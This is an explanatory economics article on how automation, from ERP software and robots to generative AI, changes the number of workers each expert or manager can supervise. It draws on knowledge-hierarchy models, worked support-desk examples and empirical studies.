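# How automation changes the number of workers each expert can supervise

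## How many workers one expert can support

The span of control is the number of workers for each expert or manager. At a software company's support desk, for example, agents answer customers' tickets, and a senior specialist helps with the tickets they cannot solve. The agents are the *workers*, the specialist is the *expert*, and each ticket that an agent brings to the specialist is a *referral*. If ten agents share one specialist, the span is ten. How many agents one specialist can support depends on how often the agents need help and how much of the specialist's time each referral takes. Automation can change both, as well as the number of agents the company needs.

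In the United States, managers had an average of 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, according to the polling firm Gallup, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013, when Gallup first measured it. The typical team is much smaller. According to Allwork.Space's *Managers are being stretched thin as average team size jumps to 12* (2026), which draws on the same data, the median team has only five or six people, and growth in very large teams drove the increase in the average; 13% of managers lead 25 people or more. A few very large teams can raise the average without changing the median. For example, if nine managers lead six people each and a tenth leads 66, the average is 12 and the median is still six.

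### Span, layers and the share of managers

A firm's span and its number of layers, or levels in the hierarchy, are related but can change separately. People tend to conflate them when they call a firm with wide spans "flat". Suppose a firm has 1,000 front-line workers and every supervisor has ten subordinates. It needs 100 supervisors for the workers, ten more to supervise those 100, and one person at the top, which makes 111 supervisors on three levels. With a span of about 32, it needs 32 supervisors and one head, which makes 33 people on two levels of supervisors. In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, Mookherjee (2009) gives the general formula, in which a firm with n layers (including the top person and the workers) and the same span s throughout has s^(n−1) workers.

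Because of that exponent, the span has to more than triple before this firm loses a level. A rise from ten to 12, roughly the recent change in Gallup's average, would cut the 111 supervisors to 92 but keep all three levels. A firm can also lose a level by shrinking, even if its span stays the same. If it goes from 1,000 workers to 100 and keeps ten to a supervisor, it drops from three levels of supervision to two.

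A third measure is the share of managers in the workforce, which is 10% in the first firm above (111 of 1,111) and about 3% in the second. This share closely follows the average span, but it does not show where in the firm the wide spans are. If each front-line supervisor has 20 workers and everyone higher up has five subordinates, 1,000 workers need 63 supervisors on four levels. With a uniform span of 17, they need 64 supervisors on three levels. The shares are almost identical, although each front-line supervisor has more workers in the first case. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure that Gallup compares with its own, about one manager for every 11.5 employees, is this kind of ratio and does not describe any particular team.

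### Why firms ration expert time

The support desk would not need its specialist if every agent knew everything, but firms rarely work that way. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) gives the standard economic explanation. It describes what economists now call a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve the common problems and pass the exceptions to people who know more.

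The argument starts from the fact that knowledge has to be acquired only once, after which its owner can use it as often as their working hours allow. Suppose one ticket in ten involves a corrupted database. If all ten agents learn to repair databases, the company pays for the training ten times, and each agent uses it on only a tenth of their tickets. The company could instead pay to train one specialist, who would use the skill all day. The economist Harold Demsetz summarized this principle as "Direction substitutes for education", a line quoted in the survey *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014).

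Workers should learn the common problems because this leaves fewer for the expert. Suppose password faults make up 20% of tickets and database faults 5%, and both take equally long to learn. If the agents learn databases and the specialist learns passwords, 20 of every 100 tickets go to the specialist. If they swap, only five do. Training costs the same and the desk solves the same tickets, so the first arrangement cannot be the best one. Garicano applies the same reasoning to every pair of layers and gets a pyramid in which each layer is smaller than the one below and handles rarer problems.

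All of this assumes that it is hard to tell in advance who can solve which problem. If tickets arrived with accurate labels, the company could send database faults straight to the specialist without an agent trying them first. In Garicano's model, an agent who fails to solve a problem learns only that it is beyond his knowledge, so he asks someone at the next level up.

In the model, a request for help takes up only the expert's time, and it takes the same amount whether or not the expert knows the answer. The variable t_c is the time an expert spends on one referral divided by the time a worker spends on one problem. If an agent needs 30 minutes for a ticket and a specialist spends 15 minutes on a referral, t_c is 0.5.

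The basic rule for the span follows from the expert's working day. Each worker handles one problem per unit of time and refers some share of them, and each referral takes t_c. A worker therefore uses up (share referred × t_c) of an expert, and one expert can support

span = 1 / (share of problems referred × expert time per referral).

If the agents refer 20% of their tickets, the span is 1 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 10. Counting hours gives the same answer, because ten agents handle 20 tickets an hour and refer four, which take the specialist an hour at 15 minutes each. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write the rule as a limit on the manager's time. Ide and Talamàs (2024) use the same formula in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* for the number of workers a firm hires per "solver", their word for the expert.

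Cutting the share of referrals by ten percentage points widens the span more when the share is already low. With t_c at 0.5, going from 40% to 30% widens the span from five to 6.7, while going from 20% to 10% widens it from ten to 20. Faster work by the agents can reduce the span. If they finish a ticket in 15 minutes instead of 30, but still refer a fifth of their tickets and still take 15 minutes of the specialist's time for each referral, t_c doubles to 1 and the span drops from ten to five. The rule gives a maximum, because referrals arrive at irregular times and a specialist with no slack will have a queue that keeps growing. A company that wants its specialist busy for 80% of the day should plan on eight agents where the rule gives ten.

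### The two-layer model

So far we have treated the share of referrals as fixed. But the firm partly controls it, because it chooses how much its workers know through hiring and training. More knowledgeable workers refer less but cost more. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, using a compact version of Garicano's hierarchy to represent a firm before it adopts AI.

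The firm has two layers, workers and experts. Problems arrive one per unit of time, and their difficulty is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A worker with knowledge x can solve any problem up to difficulty x, so the worker solves a share x of problems alone and the remaining 1 − x become referrals. The expert tells the worker the answer, and the worker finishes the job, which produces output worth 1.

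Pay depends on knowledge. A person with knowledge x earns w + ½kx², where w is the price of a unit of anybody's time and k is the premium on knowledge. The square means that each further step of knowledge costs more than the last. Experts know everything (x = 1), so an expert earns w + ½k. With one worker and (1 − x)t_c experts, the firm's profit is

profit = 1 − (w + ½kx²) − (w + ½k)(1 − x)t_c.

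Now let the firm raise x slightly. The worker's pay goes up at the rate kx, which is close to nothing for a novice and grows from there. The bill for experts goes down at the constant rate (w + ½k)t_c. It pays to keep raising x until the two are equal, that is, until kx = (w + ½k)t_c. Writing a = (k + 2w)/(2k), the best level of worker knowledge and the span that goes with it are

x0 = a·t_c and span = 1 / ((1 − x0)t_c).

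The constant a is an expert's pay divided by k. If a·t_c reaches 1, referrals are so expensive that the firm does better by hiring workers who know everything and employing no experts.

For example, Xu and colleagues use k = 0.8, w = 0.25 and t_c = 0.5, which give a = 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125 and x0 of about 0.41. Workers solve 41% of problems and refer 59%, so each worker needs about 0.3 of an expert, and the span is about 3.4. The table shows what the firm would pay per problem if it chose a different level of knowledge.

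| Share the worker solves alone (x) | Worker's pay | Experts per worker | Pay for experts | Total pay | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.266 | 0.40 | 0.260 | 0.526 | 2.5 |
| 0.41 (the best level, x0) | 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.193 | 0.509 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.394 | 0.20 | 0.130 | 0.524 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.506 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.571 | 10.0 |

The firm could reach a span of ten workers per expert by hiring workers who solve 80% of problems alone, but its wage bill would be 12% higher for the same output. A wide span therefore doesn't by itself show that a firm is efficient, and a firm that maximised its span would waste money.

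Firms with the same span can also have workers of different skill. If pay stays the same and only the length of a referral changes, a span of four is the firm's best choice when t_c is about 0.35 and again when it is about 0.88. Workers solve 28% of problems in the first case and 72% in the second, so experts answer many short questions in the first firm and fewer long ones in the second. This happens because x0 moves with t_c. When referrals take less of the experts' time, the firm hires workers who need more help. For the same reason, faster communication widens spans by less than the basic rule would suggest, and may even narrow them.

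A span of 3.4 is far below the 12.1 in Gallup's survey, but it is not a forecast, because the values of k, w and t_c are illustrative and Xu and colleagues did not estimate them from any firm. With t_c at 0.5, a span of 12 would require workers to refer only about one problem in six. The survey also counts people who formally report to a manager, who is often not the colleague who answers their hard questions. The model is more useful for showing which way a span moves, and why, than for predicting its size.

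The assumption that experts know everything looks the least realistic. Xu and colleagues assume this so that every problem gets solved and any change in the span comes from how the firm reorganises. They report that their conclusions also hold without this assumption. In Ide and Talamàs's model, solvers may fail too, and people differ in what they know from the start. The most knowledgeable workers are then matched with the most knowledgeable solvers because they refer harder problems. Those solvers have the widest spans because their workers seldom ask for help. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite some evidence for this pattern from a study of US law firms by Garicano and Thomas Hubbard, which found that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams.

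In the model, the firm also sees exactly what each applicant knows and takes pay as given, simplifications that matter more for some firms than for others. Xu and colleagues leave longer hierarchies, learning over time and the wider labour market to future work. They expect their predictions to hold best where an answer is plainly right or wrong and mistakes are expensive, as in software, law or financial analysis. In graphic design, it is harder to say what counts as an unsolved problem.

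### Monitoring, coaching and coordination

The expert in a knowledge hierarchy answers questions, whereas an older line of theory assumes that the manager's job is to make sure that people work and that orders are passed on accurately.

Mookherjee explains the model in Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) as follows. A manager's limited time and attention fix the number of people they can supervise, so a firm can grow only by adding layers, and it loses some fraction of its output at each one. Williamson was motivated by psychology experiments which found that a message degrades as it passes along a chain of people, even though each person believes they passed it on faithfully.

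Suppose each level of supervision in the 1,000-worker firm preserves 90% of what it receives. The firm then produces 73% of its potential output with three levels and 81% with two, so the span of 32 yields more output. But a supervisor with 32 subordinates has less attention for each of them, and in an extended version of the model Williamson lets the loss at each level grow with the span. If each level of the flatter firm preserves less than about 85%, it produces less than the firm with three levels. The theory's weakness is that Williamson assumes the loss without explaining it.

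Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain this. In their model, supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, so a supervisor with more subordinates is less likely to find out how much any one of them worked. Workers caught idling lose pay for the idle time and everyone else gets full pay, so people work less as the risk of being caught falls. An owner who personally watches every worker therefore soon reaches a limit. But the model puts no limit on the size of the firm, because the owner can hire supervisors, watch them in the same way, and add as many levels as necessary.

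In a later variant by Yingyi Qian, which Mookherjee also describes, anyone caught shirking loses the whole wage. The wage needed to keep people working rises in proportion to the span, so doubling the number of workers per supervisor means doubling each worker's pay.

These theories imply that different technologies widen a manager's span. A tool that helps support agents solve more tickets reduces referrals, but it doesn't help a supervisor whose problem is finding out who is working. Software that logs each agent's activity could widen that supervisor's span without making any agent more capable. Most managers presumably do some of both jobs, so a change in a firm's span does not by itself show whether handling referrals or monitoring workers got easier.

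Managers also do other things. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Mookherjee quotes, wrote that executives "coordinate, appraise and plan". McKinsey's *How to identify the right ‘spans of control’ for your organization* sorts managers into five types, from the "player/coach", with a target span of three to five people, to the "coordinator", with more than 15. These figures come from a consultancy's experience, not a controlled comparison, but they fit the idea that the content of a manager's job determines how many people they can supervise. Fortune (2026) argues that coaching is among the first things to suffer when a manager has 12 reports instead of six, and that people early in their careers lose the most.

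A worker may need coaching no matter how few problems he refers. Suppose the support specialist spends two hours of a 40-hour week, or 5%, coaching each agent. Each agent then takes up 15% of the specialist's week, including the 10% spent on referrals, so the specialist can support 6.7 agents instead of ten. Even if the agents never needed to refer another ticket, the specialist could support only 20 of them.

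## What computers, networks and robots did to spans before generative AI

A technology can widen a span by reducing either the share of problems that workers refer or the time each referral takes. Suppose the support company builds a searchable archive of old faults, so that an agent can look up a repair instead of taking the ticket to the specialist. Or suppose it installs a chat program that cuts the time an agent needs to put a question to the specialist from 15 minutes to five. Both tools seem to free the specialist to support more agents. But the archive gives the company a reason to let its agents handle more problems on their own, while the chat program gives it a reason to hire agents who know less.

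### Cheaper information and cheaper communication

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) sets out this contrast, illustrates it with ambassadors and nurses, and tests it on factories. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide on matters of war and peace because it was so hard to consult the government at home. Once consulting became easy, ministers took those decisions themselves. Nurses gained authority over the same period, because having information at hand lets them diagnose and treat many complaints that used to require a doctor.

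The model behind this is a simplified version of Garicano's hierarchy. When information becomes easier to obtain, workers can solve more kinds of problems on their own. They refer fewer problems upward, so the span widens. This holds whether information becomes easier to obtain for everyone or only for workers.

When communication becomes easier, the firm hires workers who need more help. Experts get more questions, but each takes less time, so the span can rise or fall. But Bloom and colleagues do predict that workers will decide less for themselves.

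The two-layer model of Xu and colleagues gives an idea of how large these effects are. In it, k is the premium on knowledge, so cheaper information lowers k. The table starts from their illustrative values and shows what the firm would do after each change.

| Change | Problems workers solve alone | Span |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0.8, t_c = 0.5) | 41% | 3.4 |
| Knowledge costs half as much (k = 0.4) | 56% | 4.6 |
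| Referrals take half as long (t_c = 0.25), same workers | 41% | 6.7 |
| Referrals take half as long, and the firm chooses its workers afresh | 20% | 5.0 |

Halving the length of a referral would double the span if the workers stayed the same. But with shorter referrals, the firm does best with workers who solve only a fifth of problems alone, and their extra questions cancel about half of the gain. If referrals are long to begin with, the extra questions can outweigh the gain and narrow the span. When t_c falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for instance, the share of problems that workers solve alone drops from 73% to 49%, and the span falls from 4.1 to 3.3.

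These calculations take wages as given. In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) let people differ in skill and let wages adjust across the economy. They conclude that the two kinds of technology have opposite effects on the distribution of wages. The reasoning is similar to that for a single firm, because production depends more on what experts know when asking gets easier, and more on what workers know when learning gets easier.

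### Software and intranets in factories

In the summer of 2006, interviewers from the London School of Economics telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. Bloom and colleagues matched about 950 of these firms, in the United States and seven European countries, to a commercial database of the technology each firm used. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided up the tasks. To measure the span, they asked how many people reported directly to the plant manager, and the typical answer was six or seven.

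Two of the technologies make information easier to get. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a firm's records of orders, stocks, production, staff and finance into one system. If a fire shuts down a supplier of filters, the manager of an exhaust factory can see at once how many filters are left, which orders are at risk and who else sells them. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps production workers solve design and production problems. Intranets make communication easier. Bloom and colleagues identify intranets by the data lines that connect a firm's sites.

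ERP could arguably go in either group, since managers can also use it to send instructions. To check, Bloom and colleagues had questions added to a survey of IT managers at 431 firms in Germany and Poland. On a five-point scale, the IT managers gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that ERP gives top managers more and better information, and 2.8 to the statement that it speeds up communication from top managers to employees.

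The next table shows the predictions beside the estimates, which compare firms in the same industry and country and adjust for firm size, workforce education and computers per employee.

| Technology | Outcome | Prediction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager's autonomy | Up | Up 0.19 standard deviations |
| Intranet | Plant manager's autonomy | Down | Down 0.19 standard deviations |
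| CAD/CAM | Chance that workers control pace and tasks | Up | Up 10 percentage points |
| Intranet | Chance that workers control pace and tasks | Down | Down 4 points, not significant |
| CAD/CAM | Plant manager's span | Up | Up 28% |
| Intranet | Plant manager's span | Either way | Down 2%, not significant |

The results for plant managers' autonomy are good evidence for the theory because other theories don't predict that ERP and intranets would have opposite effects. If computers mainly helped business units coordinate with each other, both ERP and intranets should have given plant managers more freedom. If they mainly let headquarters see what subordinates were doing, both should have reduced that freedom. An unmeasured difference between firms could explain the pattern, but it would have to be associated with more ERP and fewer intranets, even though firms that have one tend to have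 the other.

The evidence on spans is weaker. The estimated 28% increase would take a plant manager from about 6.6 direct reports to 8.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 60%. CAD/CAM was also rare in the data, with an average presence of only 3%, so the estimate depends on a small number of firms. Robustness checks with other controls and samples give increases of 28% to 40%, which suggests that the result isn't driven by the choice of controls, but these checks don't add any firms.

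The study may also have measured the wrong span. Bloom and colleagues expect CAD/CAM to help production workers, who then need less help from their supervisors, so the shop-floor supervisor's span should widen most. The interviewers didn't ask about that span. They asked about the plant manager's, and because the average plant in the sample had 250 employees, most of the six or seven people who report to its manager are presumably supervisors and department heads.

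Firms choose their own technology, and a firm that already gives its plant managers a lot of freedom might be more inclined to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues address this with instrumental variables, which are outside factors that affect whether a firm adopts a technology but should not affect its organisation in any other way. For ERP, they use the firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader SAP has its headquarters, because firms nearby tended to adopt earlier. For intranets, they use differences between countries in the price of data lines, which matter most in industries that rely on those lines.

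Both instruments give effects in the predicted direction that are much larger than those in the simple comparisons. The estimate for ERP rises about tenfold, to 1.9 standard deviations, in a sample of only 161 firms. Bloom and colleagues suggest that measurement error or reverse causation may have hidden part of the effect in the simple comparisons. But an effect that large from one software package is hard to believe, so I take the direction more seriously than the size.

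Neither instrument applies to the plant manager's span. Bloom and colleagues had none for CAD/CAM, so the 28% remains a correlation. For headquarters, they had no count of direct reports, so they used a rough substitute, whether the firm has more than one plant. Firms with ERP are more likely to have several plants, as the theory predicts, and so are firms with intranets. But a firm with several plants has more need for data lines between them, so having several plants may well be the reason it has an intranet.

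### Robots in Canadian workplaces

Canada makes hardly any robots, so customs records show which firms bought them. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) combined these records with tax data and a government survey of workplaces and their employees. Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu later published this joint work as *The Robot Revolution* (2021). The survey data on managers cover 3,981 workplaces from 2001 to 2006.

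Workplaces with robots cut managers while adding other staff. Between 2001 and 2006, the number of managers fell by 47% at these workplaces and by 5% at workplaces without robots, before any adjustment. When Dixon compares each workplace with itself over time and adjusts for revenue and other changes, a doubling of the robot stock is associated with about 5% fewer managers and slightly more non-managers. This implies about 6% more non-managers per manager.

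The survey also asked individual supervisors how many people they were responsible for. Dixon followed supervisors who stayed at the same level for two years and found that they became responsible for more people when their employer invested in robots. The increase is statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a person for each doubling of the robot stock.

This measure counts everyone who reports to a supervisor, directly or indirectly. A production manager with five team leaders, each supervising ten workers, would answer 55. If the firm removes the team leaders and all 50 workers report to the manager, the number of direct reports rises from five to 50, but the manager's answer falls to 50. The answer can also rise when a team leader hires someone, even though the manager's direct reports don't change. The ratio of non-managers to managers is therefore the better evidence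 that spans widened.

Dixon's main explanation is that robots reduce the need for monitoring. A robot that welds car parts does the same thing every time and doesn't tire or shirk, so managers spend less time checking work quality and effort. This explanation is closer to the supervision theories of Williamson and of Calvo and Wellisz than to Garicano's theory, because managers save time on watching people rather than on answering their questions.

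Firms with more robots also employed fewer people in middle-skilled jobs, such as machinists and technicians, and more in low-skilled and high-skilled ones. Low-skilled work is often standardised and easy to measure, which should let one manager supervise more people. The effect of more high-skilled workers is less clear, since they can solve more problems themselves but may want more advice and coaching. Statistics Canada's *The Effect of Robots on Firm Performance and Employment* (2020) gives another possible reason for wider spans: robots are easy to reprogram for new products, so firms that use them need workers who can switch between tasks and make more decisions themselves.

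To estimate how much of this the robots caused, Dixon uses an instrument based on the falling price of robots and the kind of manual work each industry did in 1995, but only for total employment. The evidence for managers comes from following the same workplaces over time and from comparing robot adopters with similar workplaces in the same industry, province and year. The matched comparison gives almost the same result as the full sample.

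Dixon found that robot investment was associated with a greater emphasis on quality, but not with a greater emphasis on reducing labour costs. This makes it less likely that firms had already decided to cut managers to save money and bought robots as part of the same plan. Firms could still have bought robots and removed managers as part of a wider reorganisation to improve quality.

### Collaboration software in US corporations

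The factory and robot studies leave some doubt about why a manager could supervise more people. Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, try to separate two possible reasons. A technology can let each manager provide more supervision, or it can reduce how much supervision workers need.

Suppose 1,000 workers each need an hour of supervision a week and a manager can supply 20 hours, so the firm needs 50 managers. Monitoring software that lets each manager do 25 hours' worth of supervision in the same time cuts this to 40. A shared planning tool that lets workers settle a fifth of their problems among themselves also cuts it to 40, because they now need only 800 hours. The span rises from 20 to 25 in both cases, but only the planning tool reduces the supervision each worker gets and leaves workers to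 make more decisions themselves. Gulati and colleagues therefore look at decision-making as well as the number of managers.

Their argument assumes that workers' need for supervision stays the same when managers can supply more of it. In Garicano's theory the need would grow, because firms rely on help more when it is easier to get. A technology that raises managers' capacity could then leave the number of managers unchanged or even increase it. This matters less for the software that Gulati and colleagues study, which they chose because it mainly reduces the need for supervision.

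Team members use the software, such as Jira or Smartsheet, to plan and divide up tasks and follow each other's progress. Gulati and colleagues tracked 3,017 listed US companies from 2010 to 2019. They counted a company as an adopter from the first year in which one of its job advertisements asked for experience with Jira, Smartsheet or a similar tool called Clarizen. They took the number of managers from online career profiles. The study compared 622 adopters with 941 similar companies that never adopted such software, from up to four years before adoption to four years after.

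After adoption, the share of managers fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to the other companies, from an average of about 25%. This is a small change, from about 3.0 non-managers per manager to 3.1. The fall was larger in services, at 1.3 points, than in manufacturing, at 0.5. Job advertisements for non-managers contained about 5% more words about making one's own decisions and 7% more social skills such as teamwork and negotiation. Both changes fit a reduced need for supervision.

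The advertisements are indirect evidence, since they show what a company wants from applicants and not who makes decisions after hiring. The tools also come with dashboards and reports, which a manager could use to keep track of more people. An increase in workers' autonomy suggests the need for supervision fell, but managers' capacity to supervise may also have grown.

The count of managers leaves out first-line supervisors, so it provides little information about the people who oversee front-line work. When Gulati and colleagues include the next level down, the fall is 1.7 points. The size of the fall also depends on the source for the total number of employees. It is 0.8 points when the total comes from company accounts, but only 0.2 points and weakly significant when the total comes from the same career profiles as the number of managers.

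This study provides stronger evidence of causation than the other two because it has several years of data on each company before and after adoption. Adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends beforehand. Adopting Tableau, a charting program with no direct use in collaboration, had no such effect. The results also hold after controlling for cloud computing and for agile development, a way of organising software projects that often comes with tools like Jira.

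Even so, companies chose when to adopt. Relative to non-adopters, their non-managerial workforce grew by about 20% after adoption and their number of managers by about 4%. Companies growing this fast are probably changing in other ways too, although the main estimate adjusts for size. When Gulati and colleagues use adoption by a company's peers as an instrument, they estimate a fall of 6.2 points, more than seven times the main estimate. But peers often face the same market pressures, which could affect the number of managers directly. Gulati and colleagues say they cannot be confident that the effect is causal.

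### Chief executives' direct reports

Spans at the top of large companies were widening well before generative AI. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) tracked reporting lines in large US companies and found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. The paper describes this trend but does not test whether technology caused it. The trend is also weak evidence about a company's average span, because the chief executive is only one of many managers.

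Later work gives little reason to credit communication technology for the rise in the number of people reporting to chief executives. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) put more emphasis on competition. Gulati and colleagues report that Guadalupe and Wulf found more levels of managers in firms that invested more in communication technology, but no effect on the number of people who reported to the chief executive. More levels would fit Garicano's theory, in which easier communication leads people to pass more problems upwards.

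Wulf (2012) later cautioned in *The Flattened Firm* that flatter companies may make more of their decisions at the top. This could happen if a company abolishes the post of chief operating officer and has its division heads report to the chief executive instead. The chief executive's span widens and the company loses a level, but the operating officer's decisions move up to the chief executive.

Dixon similarly found that in the Canadian workplaces with robots, decisions about training moved from managers to workers, while decisions about which production technology to use moved from managers to owners or headquarters. The remaining managers supervised more people and had less say over both kinds of decision.

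## When machines take over workers' routine tasks

Generative AI, which writes text, code or analysis on request, is less predictable than a factory robot. It can write a convincing but wrong reply to a customer. A firm that gives its workers' tasks to AI therefore has to decide who checks the results, and this affects how many workers and experts it needs.

### Four ways to use AI in a hierarchy

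Xu and colleagues add this problem to their two-layer model. In their first version, from 2025, they considered only an AI that helps workers with problems beyond their knowledge, and concluded that firms would hire workers who know less. In the March 2026 revision, they separate four cases. The AI can work at the worker or expert layer, and it can automate a task (do it itself) or augment a person (help them do it).

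| Case | At the support desk | Who checks the AI | Knowledge the firm wants in its workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-level automation | AI answers the simplest tickets | Agents | More than before |
| Worker-level augmentation | AI helps agents with tickets they could not solve alone | Specialists | Less |
| Expert-level automation | AI answers agents' questions in place of the specialist | Specialists | Less |
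| Expert-level augmentation | AI helps the specialist answer questions faster | Specialists | Less |

The same AI can therefore raise or lower the skill a firm looks for in workers, depending on where the firm uses it. Worker-level automation is the only case in which workers do the checking and the firm wants them to know more.

### How much worker time automation saves

In worker-level automation, the machine does the easiest share r of tasks and workers do the rest. Workers also validate everything the machine produces. If doing a task by hand takes one unit of time, validating an output takes t_v. The machine gets a task wrong with probability h, and redoing it takes a further t_r. Xu and colleagues assume that validation catches every error. The worker time needed for one unit of output is then

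W = (1 − r) + r(t_v + h·t_r) = 1 − r(1 − t_v − h·t_r).

Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes to answer a ticket by hand, 12 minutes to check a reply written by AI, and 24 minutes to redo a bad one. In the model's units, the checking time t_v is 0.4 and the redoing time t_r is 0.8. If one reply in five is bad, an AI-written reply takes an agent 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 16.8 minutes on average, 44% less than answering by hand. An AI that answers 43% of tickets would cut the total time agents need by 19%.

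Automation saves worker time only if t_v + h·t_r is less than 1, which means that the error rate has to satisfy

h < (1 − t_v)/t_r.

The limit is high here, at 75%, because a good reply saves the agent 18 minutes, while a bad one takes only six minutes longer than answering the ticket by hand. Xu and colleagues assume that t_v + t_r is greater than 1, so that an error always adds time. Otherwise automation would save time at any error rate.

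Managers seem to agree that firms should automate simple tasks first and have people check the results. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm had extra entry-level work, described at random as either standardised or requiring judgement. Managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work required judgement. Even for standardised work, they rated the importance of human review at 4.3 out of 5. But the scenario was hypothetical, and the researchers did not ask who would do the reviewing.

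*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, applies nearly the same formula to professional work. Professionals estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, though this could be too high or too low. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for reviewing a model's attempt, so t_v is about 0.27. In the calculation, the professional does the whole task by hand if the attempt isn't good enough, so t_r is 1 and the model saves time only if it fails less than 73% of the time. GPT-4o failed to beat the human professional's work 87.5% of the time and would have slowed professionals down. GPT-5 failed 61% of the time and would have made them 1.12 times as fast.

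Newer models have replaced both of these, and the test for failure was strict. Other professionals reviewed the attempts that GPT-5 had lost and most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A firm that redid only the bad and catastrophic attempts would redo fewer than one in five of all outputs, and its professionals would work more than twice as fast as without AI.

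Validation also limits how much time a perfect machine could save. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same figures that professionals who review every output could become at most about 3.6 times as fast, even if the machine never failed. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' model, W can never fall below t_v.

### Why the firm wants fewer workers who know more

The machine takes over tickets that agents could already solve, so it doesn't reduce the number of questions they bring to the specialist. But the firm now has fewer agents to pay, which makes it cheaper to hire agents who know more.

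Before AI, the firm chose the level of worker knowledge x at which the cost of a little more knowledge, kx, equalled the saving in expert time, (w + ½k)t_c. With automation, only W workers are needed per unit of output, so the cost of extra knowledge falls to kxW. The saving is the same as before. Setting the two equal gives

x = x0/W,

where x0 is the best level before AI. In the support desk example, x0 is 0.41. When W falls to 0.81, the best level rises to 0.50.

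A more accurate machine therefore raises the skill the firm looks for, even though a machine that makes more mistakes might seem to need better people to watch it. Fewer mistakes mean less work to redo and fewer workers, so each step of extra knowledge costs the firm less.

Firms have a second reason to hire workers who know more. Xu and colleagues assume that workers can check and redo only tasks they could have done themselves, so workers must know at least enough to do the tasks the machine can handle. With this skill floor, the firm chooses the larger of r and x0/W, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the floor starts to bind when the machine does about 53% of tasks.

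The floor also makes automation harder to justify, because once the machine can do more than workers could before AI, the firm has to pay for better workers just to check it. The highest error rate at which automation is worthwhile drops from 75% to 67% when the machine does 60% of tasks, and to 51% when it does 90%.

Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of the tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Employment in these jobs fell by a third, while real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, which describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson. In their paper *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson argue that automation raises wages when the remaining tasks require more expertise, but that fewer people then qualify for the job.

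Xu and colleagues' model gives a different reason. In it, the firm would want better workers even if the remaining tasks were no harder, because it pays fewer people for their knowledge and needs them to check the machine. The bookkeeping figures fit either explanation.

### How the span narrows and then widens

Expert time per unit of output is still (1 − x)t_c, and dividing worker time by it gives the span. While the floor does not bind,

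span = W²/((W − x0)t_c),

and once it does,

span = W/((1 − r)t_c).

The table uses the values Xu and colleagues chose for their illustration (k = 0.8, w = 0.25, t_c = 0.5, t_v = 0.4 and t_r = 0.8), with an error rate of 20%.

| Share of tasks the machine does (r) | Worker time (W) | Worker knowledge (x) | Expert time | Total pay per unit of output | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.297 | 0.509 | 3.37 |
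| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.277 | 0.481 | 3.29 |
| 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.249 | 0.446 | 3.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.420 | 3.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.393 | 6.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.379 | 12.08 |

At first the span narrows slightly, from 3.37 agents per specialist to 3.25. When the AI answers 43% of tickets, a company with 337 agents and 100 specialists would go to about 273 agents and 84 specialists, losing 19% of its agents and 16% of its specialists. The remaining agents ask specialists more questions per hour because the easy tickets that used to fill much of their day are gone. The change in span is so small that the company might not notice it.

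The span narrows if workers know less than half of the problem range and widens if they know more. A 1% cut in worker time raises x, the share of the range workers know, by about 1% of its value. When x is below one half, this reduces referrals by less than 1%, so the number of workers falls faster than the number of experts. When x is above one half, referrals fall by more than 1%, so the number of experts falls faster.

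The steep rise at the end has a different cause. Once the floor binds, worker knowledge rises in step with r, and referrals fall towards zero as the machine's share of tasks nears 100%. Worker time falls much more slowly because someone still has to check each output. When the machine does 90% of tasks, workers spend about five-sixths of their time checking and redoing its work.

Workers in this example still depend on experts, even though each expert can supervise 12 of them. Workers know exactly as much as the machine, so they cannot solve any of the remaining 10% of problems and take them all to an expert. They now use their knowledge only to check and correct the machine.

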